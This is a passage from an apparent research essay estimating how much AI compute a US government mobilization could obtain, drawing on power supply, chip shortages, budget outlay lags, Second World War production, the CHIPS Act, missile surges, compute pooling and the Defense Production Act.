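They also suggested expanding the power supply at Abilene or at Homer City, Pennsylvania, by taking over existing power stations nearby. By their estimate, raising either site to 7.4 GW would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. For 27 GW, the shares are 15 and 47 percent. The three Texas stations that they named produce 5.8 GW between them. Both sites lie in the grid regions that expect shortages, so other customers would notice. (How far the law allows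 a government to do this is a separate question.)

Cost would also matter more. Berg and Ho put the power plants at about $8 billion. On-site generation for 27 GW would cost between $53 billion and $161 billion, assuming the IEA's 30 to 70 percent of spare capacity and Patel's range of prices. Three years of spending at the Apollo level come to $732 billion, and Berg and Ho set aside 20 percent of that, or $146 billion, for everything except hardware. The low end of the range would fit within that allowance if the project spent little on buildings and cooling, but the high end would exceed it.

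Their broader conclusion holds up better if the project does not need one enormous site. They chose a single site as the hardest case. The private companies whose chips make up most of their second estimate are already arranging power for those chips, so the government would need little additional electricity if it left the chips where they were and trained across many sites. Researchers at Epoch AI have sketched how a 10 GW training run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but nobody has yet trained a frontier model that way at such a scale.

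### Power or chips?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and called meeting that need a significant challenge. US electricity demand had grown by less than 1 percent a year for two decades, so utilities had little recent practice in building quickly.

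Others think chips will run short first. Epoch AI expects power problems to delay construction by months, not years. Patel says power supply chains are far simpler than chip supply chains and have many more companies that can step in. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that AI data centres worldwide will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031, with growth slowing mainly because of the limited supply of EUV lithography machines.

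If power were scarcer than chips, chips would pile up in warehouses, buyers would take longer to put them to use, and owners would unplug old chips to make room for new ones. If chips were scarcer, finished buildings would stand empty and owners would keep old chips running.

In 2026 most of the evidence fits a shortage of chips. Rents have risen for the H100, which uses much more electricity per FLOP than newer chips, so owners evidently don't need to free up its power for those chips. Memory and server prices have also climbed, which would be odd if buyers lacked the power to run what they had already ordered. The shorter wait at CoreWeave between delivery and paid use also fits a chip shortage. Where's Your Ed At's *Where are all the data centers* described a finished third building at Abilene with hardly any equipment inside, but this is weak evidence because Epoch AI allows 150 days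 to fit out a building after the roof is complete.

Some evidence, however, suggests that power and data centres may not keep up with the chips. Patel says data-centre delays have kept CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft and others from delivering some of the capacity they had promised. According to Archdesk, which sells construction software, the research firm Sightline Climate found that only about 5 GW of the 16 GW developers had scheduled for 2026 was under construction. The IEA reports that both power equipment and chips have become harder to get.

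State spending at mobilization scale would not necessarily reverse this, because the chip shortage limits how much new power the project can use. Suppose a government matched private spending in 2027, when private buyers would otherwise take about 34 GW of chips. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, the government would get about 21 GW, of which only 9 GW would come from extra production. The other 12 or 13 GW would be chips that private buyers had expected to receive. Many of those buyers would have powered buildings ready but no chips to put in them, and the government could rent those buildings.

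If 70 percent of the displaced buyers were in the United States, as the current location of AI data centres suggests, the country would need about 13 GW more power than it would without the project. That is a lot to add in a year, but less than half of the roughly 32 GW that the budget would seem to require at current prices. If chip output grew more in response to the spending, or if the government insisted on a single site, power would become a tighter limit than chip supply.

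Data are becoming available to test whether the delay between a chip's sale and its first use is growing. Epoch AI now tracks 86 AI data centres that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Its count of operating chips still assumes the length of the delay, but researchers could check whether it is growing by comparing the power capacity that comes into service at those sites with the chips their owners buy.

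## How long has emergency public money taken to become hardware?

Shortages of chips and power would slow any buyer. A government also has to complete a legal process to release the money before it can order anything. In past emergencies, officials have cut that process to a few weeks, but the hardware still took years to arrive unless someone had started building the factories beforehand.

### From a vote to a payment

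US federal spending goes through four steps. Congress first authorises a programme, which establishes it in law but usually provides no money. It then passes an appropriation, which lets an agency commit a fixed sum. The agency obligates the money when it signs a contract, and the outlay occurs when the Treasury pays the bill.

A budget announced for a given year is normally an appropriation, so the Treasury pays out much of it in later years. The Pentagon has three years to sign contracts with a year's procurement money, or five for warships, and another five years to pay the bills. According to its published rates, it expects to pay out roughly a fifth of an appropriation in the first year for equipment as a whole, and nearer a tenth for warships.

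The lag was much larger in the Second World War. By May 1942 Congress had authorised $165 billion for the war, while military outlays in the fiscal year ending that June were about $26 billion.

Suppose Congress appropriates 100 a year for a three-year programme, and the Treasury pays out each appropriation over five years at 20, 35, 25, 12 and 8 percent. The first-year rate of 20 percent roughly matches the Pentagon's average, and the other rates are illustrative.

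| Year | Appropriated | Paid out | Paid out so far, as a share of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 7% |
| 2 | 100 | 55 | 25% |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 52% |
| 4 | 0 | 72 | 76% |
| 5 | 0 | 45 | 91% |

At the end of the third year, the government has paid out only about half the money. If AI hardware followed this schedule, a projection that converts three annual budgets into chips by that date, as Berg and Ho's does, would be too high by a factor of almost two.

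Finished chips should arrive sooner than fighter aircraft, because a buyer near the front of the queue can take delivery within a year. Gas turbines and new factories would take at least as long as weapons. Buyers can also pay before the hardware arrives, as SoftBank did for gas turbines and governments do for weapons.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In 1942 the Planning Committee of the War Production Board, the agency that directed US wartime industry, tried to work out how much of the war budget the country's industry could deliver. The economist Robert Nathan chaired the committee, and Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, ran its research. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) contain the committee's estimates and much of the argument that followed.

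| Munitions and war construction | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, February 1942 estimate | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Feasible, September 1942 estimate | $45–47 billion | $75–80 billion |
| Official goal, autumn 1942 | $55 billion | $92 billion, or $97 billion with work left over from 1942 |

The February estimate for 1943 was nearly half of the national income the committee expected that year. Mobilization for AI would take a far smaller share of the economy but would fall on a much narrower set of industries.

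Kuznets based his September limit on how fast output had been rising and how fast it could reasonably be expected to keep rising. He did not derive it from a shortage of any one material, since he thought that a shortage of steel or copper often hid a shortage of some component, and that solving one would expose another. The materials figures also supported a limit. Stacy May, the board's director of statistics, reported that supplies would fall 26 percent short for copper and 14 percent short for aluminium.

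The committee feared that a budget far above capacity would reduce output, because manufacturers would start more than they could finish, leaving plants without workers or materials and components without their matching parts. Production was already well ahead of schedule for easy items and well behind for many harder ones. A staff study found that companies had been building up inventories faster than their sales justified, partly because the armed services lent them money without considering how the companies would use it.

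Kuznets saw some advantage in ambitious goals, which pushed everyone to work harder and put pressure on civilian production. He thought such goals would do no harm if the government could keep the parts of the programme in balance, but it could not yet do so.

General Brehon Somervell, who ran supply for the army, wanted the board to reject these findings and suppress them, according to a Hoover Institution review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a book on the dispute. He did admit that the 1942 goals would probably be met about three months late. That was close to Kuznets's view, since the gap between $97 billion and $75 billion equals about three and a half months of production at the lower rate.

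On 13 October the board resolved that the programme could not be achieved. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the limit for 1943 was roughly $75 billion and proposed moving some deliveries into 1944. The Joint Chiefs later cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion. The cuts could not be even, because the president would not reduce the roughly $49 billion for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies. Kuznets calculated that everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion to reach his limit.

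Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, concluded from the board's documents that Kuznets and Nathan had an immediate effect on war spending in 1942 and 1943. But between February and September they raised their own limit for 1943 by a quarter to a third. Rising prices may explain part of the increase, but it suggests that a careful estimate made early in a mobilization can be well below what industry achieves.

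### How fast munitions output grew

*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reports that the official index of munitions output rose 78 percent between 1942 and 1943. Kuznets's measure, which allows for inefficiency in the new war plants, rose 68 percent. Tom Davidson's takeoff model uses growth on this scale as a reference point.

The annual figures make the response look faster than it was. Using monthly data, Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that production of most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and levelled off or declined from late 1943 or early 1944. But the government had begun organising for war production in May 1940, and Hacker (2025) notes in *Arsenal of Democracy* that most of the specialised munitions plants were already built and operating before the United States entered the war. Steep growth therefore began about a year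 and a half after the first steps, and the peak came after three and a half years. Planners between the wars had expected the whole process to take 18 months.

Government money paid for much of the new capacity. The army's official history, cited by the Independent Institute, found that the expansion of war plants in the three years to 1943 equalled half of all investment in manufacturing facilities over the previous two decades. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* gives an estimate that federal investment raised the economy's productive capacity by as much as 50 percent.

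Official munitions prices hardly changed between 1942 and 1943, but they are a poor measure of the resources used, because the government controlled prices and paid many contractors their costs plus a fee. Kuznets estimated that war industries in the first half of 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. If that is right, each unit of output took about a third more resources than it would have in an established industry.

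### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

At first the government managed shortages by ranking orders. A manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order, a method that survives in the Defense Production Act. Officials did not want blame for delays, so they gave the top rating to almost everything, and contractors passed it on to their own suppliers. The government then added ratings above A-1, but those were overused in the same way. Even a top rating did not guarantee that its holder would get steel.

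The Controlled Materials Plan replaced much of this with allotted quantities of materials. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), it took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July. Each quarter the board divided the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminium among 14 agencies, which passed their shares on to contractors. For the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the expected supply, and the board allotted them 16.9 million.

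Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree with the many historians who credit this plan with the success of war production. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Agencies did not use all their allotments, which suggests that metal was no longer very scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, and both then fell because orders fell. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the earlier delay to the time it takes to build factories, and they argue that markets did much of the coordination.

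The plan came too late to cause the growth of 1942, but a smaller effect is harder to rule out. The board announced the plan in November 1942, so agencies had months to prepare for it, and the cuts of that autumn had already removed some of the excess demand. The cuts may explain the ample supplies of 1943 better than either rationing or the market does.

The 1942 record suggests that if a government orders more AI hardware than suppliers can make, it should expect hoarding and mismatched deliveries as well as higher prices. One example of a mismatch is chips arriving before there is power to run them. An example of hoarding would be some buyers stockpiling memory as a precaution while others lack it for their processors.

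### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the nearest American precedent for public spending on chip factories. Congress had authorised the grants in January 2021 but did not fund them for 19 months. The 2022 law provided $39 billion for manufacturing grants, with $19 billion available immediately and $5 billion in each of the next four fiscal years. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for fabs and their equipment.

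| Step | Date | Months after signature |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden signs the act | August 2022 | 0 |
| Commerce Department opens the first round of applications | February 2023 | 6 |
| First preliminary agreement, with BAE Systems | December 2023 | 16 |
| First final award, to Polar Semiconductor | September 2024 | 25 |
| Final award of $6.6 billion to TSMC | November 2024 | 27 |
| TSMC's second Arizona fab due to start production | third quarter of 2027 | about 60 |

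After a final award, the department pays in stages as the company reaches agreed milestones, so most grant money leaves the Treasury later than the table implies.

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started building it in 2021, when the CHIPS Act was still only a prospect, although some accounts treat the fab as an early result of the act. Volume production began at the end of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022, so it will have taken nearly five years from announcement to output if the present schedule holds.

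The slow grants did not necessarily delay construction, because the tax credit needs no negotiation and companies could count on it from the day the law passed. Micron broke ground on a memory fab in Idaho a month after the law was signed and expects its first wafers in 2027. According to the US Treasury, spending on building computer and electronics factories roughly quadrupled between the start of 2022 and mid-2023. Some of those projects predated the law, but a subsidy that firms can calculate in advance evidently works faster than one they have to apply for.

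Money also cannot make a company finish a fab that it has no customers for. The US chipmaker Intel won an award of up to $7.9 billion for projects in four states, including a new site in Ohio. It originally planned to start producing chips there in 2025, but in early 2025 it delayed the start to 2030 or 2031.

The act's effect on prices is hard to isolate. In January 2023 TSMC told investors that a fab building could cost four to five times as much to construct in the United States as in Taiwan. That comparison excludes the machines, which make up most of a fab's cost, and the gap reflects American labour and permitting more than a bidding war. Even so, a government that insists on domestic factories gets fewer of them for its money.

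A state in a hurry could skip most of the 27 months between the signing of the CHIPS Act and TSMC's final award. That would probably bring production forward by less than the time skipped, because companies started building before the awards were final. The state would still face the three and a half to five years that the Arizona fabs took.

### Missiles after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent large numbers of missiles from its own stocks and tried to replace them quickly. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four weapons that the army buys and that officials or manufacturers wanted to produce faster.

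| Weapon | Purchases before the war | Money after the invasion | Change in production rate, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger (portable anti-aircraft missile) | none by the US for 18 years | $624 million contract in May 2022 | no replacement deliveries until mid-2026 |
| Javelin (anti-tank missile) | line barely active | over 2,000 ordered in May 2022; three-year contract in 2023 worth up to $7 billion | +14% |
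| GMLRS (guided artillery rocket) | over 26,000 in 2017–21 | replacement orders in late 2022; larger contract in 2024 | +40% |
| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot interceptor) | over 1,000 in 2015–21 | $755 million | more than +100% |

Legal and administrative steps caused little delay. The army received extra money for Stingers on 1 May 2022 and placed an order within 20 days, using a type of contract that lets work begin before final terms are agreed. The missiles took about four more years, although the first estimate was that production could resume in 2023. Engineers had to redesign some parts of the seeker that were no longer on the market, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired.

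Javelin's manufacturer hoped to double output but ran short of solid rocket motors, labour and test equipment, and the maximum production rate fell after the invasion. Rocket motors have almost no civilian market, so their makers had little reason to keep spare capacity. Those makers depend on about 1,000 lower-tier suppliers, by one estimate.

The two weapons that did better benefited from earlier decisions. Before the war, the GMLRS programme had bought a lifetime supply of a critical chip and begun to bring in another supplier of rocket motors. The PAC-3 manufacturer, which already planned to make 500 missiles a year, had started expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022. It then reached 550 a year sooner than expected.

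Because all four weapons received emergency money, Loidolt concludes that procurement and investment before the crisis explain the differences. Loidolt acknowledges that the four are neither a random sample nor perfectly comparable. The weapons also differ in more than their purchasing history. For example, GMLRS and PAC-3 MSE are newer designs, so fewer of their parts had gone out of production.

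The emergency money may also have been slow rather than ineffective. Loidolt (2026), in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production*, writes that the money's full results are still to come. Output of ordinary 155-millimetre artillery shells, which the comparison leaves out, rose sharply after 2022. Shells are much simpler than missiles, so new money may increase their output more within two years.

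Contract values are a poor guide to unit prices because they can include the cost of restarting a dormant production line. In September 2022 the army agreed to pay $311 million for 1,800 Javelins, or about $173,000 each. The Stinger contract covered about 1,300 missiles, or $480,000 each, but the total also included test equipment and the replacement of obsolete parts.

PAC-3 MSE output doubled in two years, growing by about 41 percent a year. Unit sales of Nvidia's leading AI chips grew almost as fast in 2025, by 36 percent, without any emergency programme.

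### The three cases compared

| | Money committed | Time to output | Growth in units | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | $165 billion authorised by May 1942 | steep growth about 1.5 years after preparations began, peak after 3.5 | munitions up 68–78% in 1943 | nearly flat under price controls; war plants about 25% less efficient |
| CHIPS Act | $39 billion in grants, plus a tax credit | about 5 years for fabs announced after the law | almost none yet from those fabs | US fab buildings 4–5 times the cost in Taiwan |
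| Missiles | $5.3 billion for production capacity, plus orders | 20 days to a first contract, 4 years to a Stinger | 0 to over 100% in two years | no clean comparison |

The $5.3 billion covers several munitions, including shells. As a share of the economy, the CHIPS Act and the missile programmes were tiny compared with mobilization, so they are better evidence about delays than about how much a very large budget would raise prices.

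### Did pressure make factories more productive?

Productivity gains are the strongest wartime evidence against pessimism. By 1944 the Willow Run plant near Detroit was producing a B-24 bomber every hour, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Aircraft makers had known since the 1930s that labour per plane falls by about a fifth each time total output doubles. After five doublings, a plane takes about a third of the hours the first one did.

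In *Learning by Necessity* (2024), Ethan Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, uses archival data on individual aircraft production lines to test whether demand itself caused such gains. The government may have sent more orders to plants that were already improving, which would skew a simple comparison. To avoid this, Ilzetzki uses changes in military strategy, which shifted demand between types of aircraft for reasons unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing.

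He found that higher demand raised productivity, measured in physical output, mostly in plants whose capacity was already tight. Managers there improved production methods, moved work to outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity could hire more people or use more floor space, and they changed less. If this holds generally, an estimate that keeps productivity fixed will understate what a mobilized industry can produce.

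By contrast, the economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell during the war, because companies had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and shortages and hoarding left workers and machines idle. He also doubts that experience making bombers and tanks helped much when factories went back to civilian goods.

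Both can be right, since Ilzetzki studied aircraft lines that repeated the same task under growing pressure, while Field also counts the losses from switching production and the industries that ran short of supplies. Kuznets's estimates fit this reading, because he thought the war plants started far behind established industries and then caught up quickly. For a compute projection, Field's point about interrupted supplies matters much more than his point about the postwar years, since a buyer who creates shortages of memory or power would cause the same stoppages.

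### What would be different for chips

In the early 1940s the United States had a large civilian industry that could switch to weapons. Tassava calls this conversion the key issue in American economic life from 1940 to 1942, and notes that many executives resisted it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's monthly data show the benefit of having this industry. Combat and motor vehicles were the one group that did not speed up suddenly after Pearl Harbor. They attribute this partly to trucks, which the army could buy straight from existing civilian lines.

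A car factory cannot make processors. The closest capacity that could be converted is the chipmaking capacity that now serves phones and computers, and private AI buyers are already using it up. Conversion would work better for generators, which engine makers can supply, and for buildings, since construction firms can move from offices to data centres.

AI chips have an advantage over Stingers, however, because their production lines are busy, their suppliers are expanding and their designs are current. They resemble PAC-3 MSE, whose output doubled because a factory expansion begun in 2019 was finished just when the emergency came. A government that began spending on AI in 2027 would benefit from fabs that chipmakers started in 2024 and 2025. Those fabs would have made chips for private buyers anyway, so buying their output would add little to the total supply. A new domestic chipmaker would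 be closer to the Stinger case because it would have to train a workforce and find suppliers.

Wartime learning would carry over only partly to chip fabs. Aircraft plants learned to use less labour per plane, but a fab's output depends mainly on its machines, which already run day and night. Experience does raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. But if 80 percent already work, even a perfect process would produce only 25 percent more working chips. New production methods, new memory types and new fabs start with lower yields, so they have more to gain.

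The extra experience from a state project would also be modest. Suppose a factory has made 1 million chips and would make another million next year. If government orders doubled next year's output, cumulative output would reach 3 million instead of 2 million. At the aircraft industry's rate of learning, that would cut labour per chip by about 12 percent, and labour is a small part of an advanced chip's cost.

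Ilzetzki's broader mechanism may still apply, since chipmakers under pressure are already getting more output from their existing fabs. But the aircraft plants he studied relied partly on outside suppliers, which works only when suppliers have spare capacity, and the makers of high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines have very little. Learning could therefore raise chip output by some tens of percent at most in 2027 and 2028. A gain several times larger would need factories that are not yet under construction.

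## How much compute could a government take over instead of buying?

A government doesn't have to wait for new chips if it can use the ones that companies already run. It could merge the leading AI developers into one project, as Berg and Ho imagine, or order cloud companies to serve a state project first. The chips already have buildings and power, so shortages of memory and turbines would not delay the project. But pooling raises the project's share of the world's compute only once, and after that the project can grow only as fast as the total does.

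### Who holds the compute

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of the best-supplied developers could use at the end of 2025, counting rented and owned chips. It considers these estimates more tentative than its usual data. The developers' shares of worldwide compute assume that 16 million H100e were operating.

| Developer | H100e | Share of world total | Main basis for the estimate |
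|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | 12% | a little under half of Google's chips |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% | disclosed data-centre power of 1.9 GW |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 6% | an OpenAI memo and Amazon's Indiana site |
| Meta's AI lab | about 1 million | 6% | roughly half of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 4% | two sites in Memphis and some smaller ones |

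OpenAI's share would be 14 percent if only 12 million H100e were operating, so Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 15 percent. The five developers together probably had less than half of the total. The rest of the compute ran recommendation systems for social media and advertising, served smaller developers and openly available models, or was used for work on images, biology and robotics.

A project that merged all five would have had about 6.3 million H100e, or 3.7 times as much as OpenAI. At most, a US government could take over every AI chip in the country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. At that share, the US total would have been 11.5 million H100e, or 6.8 times OpenAI's. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that pooling would multiply the largest project's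 compute by four to five, which is between these two multiples.

### A gain that comes once

Suppose the leading developer has 10 percent of the world's compute, and the total grows 2.5-fold a year. In year 1 the government pools 45 percent of the total into one project.

| Year | World total | Leading developer without pooling | Pooled project | Project's growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
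| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 (not yet pooled) | |
| 1 | 250 | 25 | 113 | 11-fold |
| 2 | 625 | 63 | 281 | 2.5-fold |
| 3 | 1,563 | 156 | 703 | 2.5-fold |

The project continues to have 4.5 times the compute the leading developer would have had. Berg and Ho say consolidation alone would bring AI scaling forward by about a year. That fits the recent growth of OpenAI's compute, which has roughly quadrupled each year.

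Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* has the same pattern. He guesses that after wake-up, spending on the largest training run will at first grow at a continuous rate of 97 percent a year, or about 2.6-fold. Only 22 points of that come from making more chips, and the other 75 come from giving the largest run a bigger share of them. Once that share reaches its limit, growth drops to 22 percent, or about 1.25-fold a year. He counts improvements in chips separately.

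Pooling compute would also gain a government less if private companies concentrate it themselves. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. If they split the 80 percent evenly, pooling every chip in the world would give a government project only 2.5 times as much compute as either company. Anthropic is still moving in that direction. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

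In his 2025 compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, Romeo Dean expects much of this concentration to happen without a state project. He projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by the end of 2027, mostly because the world's compute grows tenfold and partly because the company's share rises from 5 to 20 percent. Dean expected that company to have about 9 percent of the world's compute in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 10 to 15 percent for OpenAI suggests that concentration is slightly ahead of his forecast.

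China is the forecast's example of a state pooling compute. China keeps about 13 percent of the world's compute but shifts nearly all of it to a single national effort. The compute it devotes to advanced AI therefore rises from 2 or 3 percent of the world total to 12 percent.

### Taking a year's output

A government could also take the next year's chips before anyone installs them. Davidson describes one large actor buying most of the annual output of TSMC or Nvidia and using it to make the largest training run 100 times larger. When he wrote, the AI chip market was worth about $20 billion a year, and the largest known run had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation the world's chips could do in a year.

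The same deal would now cost more and achieve less. Buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, so half of that year's output would have cost about $100 billion even if the price had not risen. Those chips would have provided about 6.5 million H100e, 3.8 times OpenAI's total at the end of the year. That is about as much as merging the five developers would provide, because the world's compute is growing so fast that most of it is less than a year old.

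Private companies have also reserved much of the future output. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026. Counting leases and later deals, the outlet puts the total at roughly $800 billion, with some commitments running to 2036. Anthropic can't cancel most of these contracts unless the supplier defaults. A government that wanted the same chips would have to buy out customers or use legal powers to move ahead of them.

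### How much of the pool can one training run use?

Davidson thinks a single run could realistically use at most about 10 percent of the arithmetic the world's chips can do in a year. His example is a run that uses 30 percent of the world's compute for four months, which he calls "somewhat aggressive".

At the end of 2025, 30 percent of the world's compute was 4.8 million H100e. Running those chips for four months at 40 percent utilisation would give 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 3. But OpenAI could have reached more than a third of that by using all its own chips for one run, so combining several owners' chips adds a factor of less than three. Most of the hundredfold increase comes from using far more of the existing chips for a single run. Developers have probably trained larger models since Grok 3, which would reduce the room for growth, but Epoch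 AI notes that training runs grew more slowly than infrastructure for a time, which left more compute available relative to the size of a run.

Developers use so much of their compute outside final training runs partly because they have customers to serve. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. At least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. A government could use most of that 66 percent without cutting off customers, but final training runs are only one part of it.

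Research takes much of the rest. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The remainder went to experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material that other models generate. The OpenAI estimate counts only released models as final training runs, so a large abandoned run would appear under research. Even so, three companies of very different sizes show the same pattern.

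Dean estimates a higher share for training, about 40 percent of the leading company's compute from 2024 to 2026. He expects that share to fall to 20 percent by late 2027, when experiments would take 35 percent. If a national project pooled 45 percent of the world's compute and spent the same 20 percent of it on training runs, those runs would use 9 percent of the world total, close to Davidson's limit of 10 percent.

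A mixed collection of chips is also harder to use than the same amount of compute in one kind of chip. In a large training run, the chips repeatedly stop to exchange results, so fast chips wait for slow ones. Anthropic's compute comes from four families of chips, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and each needs its own software. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI data. If 72 percent of the Blackwell chips were in the United States, those chips made up 36 percent of the world's compute, and a run on Davidson's scale would need five out of every six of them.

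Users would also miss Blackwell chips most, because these chips provided 73 percent of the world's estimated capacity to serve AI agents. That capacity depends heavily on memory and on links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this growth with a 2.6-fold increase in computing power over the same period. Counting chips in H100e therefore understates how much the newest ones contribute to serving users and generating synthetic data.

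The distance between sites is the largest obstacle. At the end of 2025 the biggest sites each held around 500,000 H100e, about 3 percent of the world total. Four months of training on one of them would give 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenth of the run in Davidson's example. A government could order the owners of a dozen sites to cooperate, but that would not solve the technical problem of training one model across all of them.

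### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president place priority orders that a company must accept and fill before its other work. The company then passes the priority on to its own suppliers. The president can also allocate scarce goods, services and facilities among users. But to control distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption elsewhere. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

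Berg and Ho count more than 100 uses of the Defense Production Act during the COVID pandemic. They also note that the Manhattan Project used a similar power, an AAA rating, to get its orders filled first. A single AI project could probably avoid the wartime problem of too many top-rated orders, as long as officials didn't extend its rating to everything else.

Because the act covers services, a priority order could presumably go to a cloud company for computing time as well as to Nvidia for chips. This might be the simplest way to pool compute, since the owners would keep running their own machines. The act protects a company from liability for damages if it breaks other contracts to comply with an order, so much of the loss would fall on the customers it drops.

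The DPA does not let the president seize chips or data centres. The original act included powers to requisition property and control prices, but Congress let both lapse in 1953. The president can still allocate materials and equipment to increase domestic energy supplies, but Berg and Ho overstate this power when they write that the act can requisition the means of generating energy. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills. The Military Selective Service Act allows the government to take over a plant that refuses an order for the armed forces, but a general takeover of AI companies would need new legislation.

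The government would also owe compensation. At $3 an hour for each H100e, 4.8 million of them for four months would cost about $42 billion, or 0.13 percent of GDP. With the earlier corrections, Berg and Ho's three-year, $732 billion programme gives about the same 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Buying leaves the government owning the chips, but taking over existing compute is much cheaper for a single run. The cost is this low only because the owners can't refuse, since renting 30 percent of the world's compute on the open market would push the price far above $3 an hour.

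The US government could use the Defense Production Act to give priority orders to Nvidia, Micron, Google and Amazon, but not to foreign suppliers such as TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML. The act does cover their American subsidiaries, but TSMC's Arizona fabs make only a small part of its output. The Pentagon and several allied governments have agreed to help each other get priority for defence orders, but foreign companies take part voluntarily.

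The government can still reach some foreign production indirectly. Nvidia has reserved a large part of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so an order to Nvidia would redirect the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. The order could not make TSMC take capacity from Apple's phone chips or build another fab. It would also cut off Nvidia's foreign customers, and their governments could respond by holding back memory or chipmaking machines that the project needs.

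### Paying less than the market price

Priority orders do not lower the price. The current rules bar sellers from charging the government more than other customers for a comparable order, but if the market price doubles, the government pays double too. To pay less, the government would need a new price-control law.

The earlier example shows what such a law could do. Private buyers and the government each spend 100, the supply elasticity is 0.5, and output at the old price of 1 is 100 units.

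| Arrangement | Price others pay | World output | Government gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bidding | 1.59 | 126 | 63 | 63 |
| Price frozen at 1 for everyone, government served first | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Government takes 100 units at 1, free market for the rest | 2.15 | 147 | 100 | 47 |

A general freeze gives the government everything it ordered, but suppliers have no reason to make more, so output stays at 100 and private buyers get nothing. In the last row, suppliers sell a fixed quota at a low price and everything beyond it at a high price, so they have a strong reason to expand. The government takes the rent on its quota, and private buyers pay for the extra production.

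That result depends on suppliers trusting that the quota will stay fixed. A company may not build a new fab if it suspects the government will claim that fab's output at the old price too.

The suppliers that most need to expand are mostly outside US jurisdiction. A price limit on Nvidia's chips would cut into its large margin and might hardly affect production at first, provided Nvidia still paid TSMC and the memory makers in full. Over time, it would leave Nvidia with less money for designing better chips and for the early, non-cancellable orders that persuade those suppliers to expand. A limit on what Nvidia could pay for memory would only send the memory to other buyers.

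A government that bought data-centre hardware at cost would probably save less than half of the total bill. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent suggests that buying at cost would make its chips four times cheaper, not the twenty times that some people argue. If all the hardware in a data centre carried that margin and made up 65 percent of the bill, the total would fall by roughly half, but many of the other parts carry lower margins. Cost-based contracts also give a supplier little reason to keep its costs down. If the chip factories are already full, a lower bill would let the government take a larger share of the world's chips without increasing the supply.

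### What other users would lose

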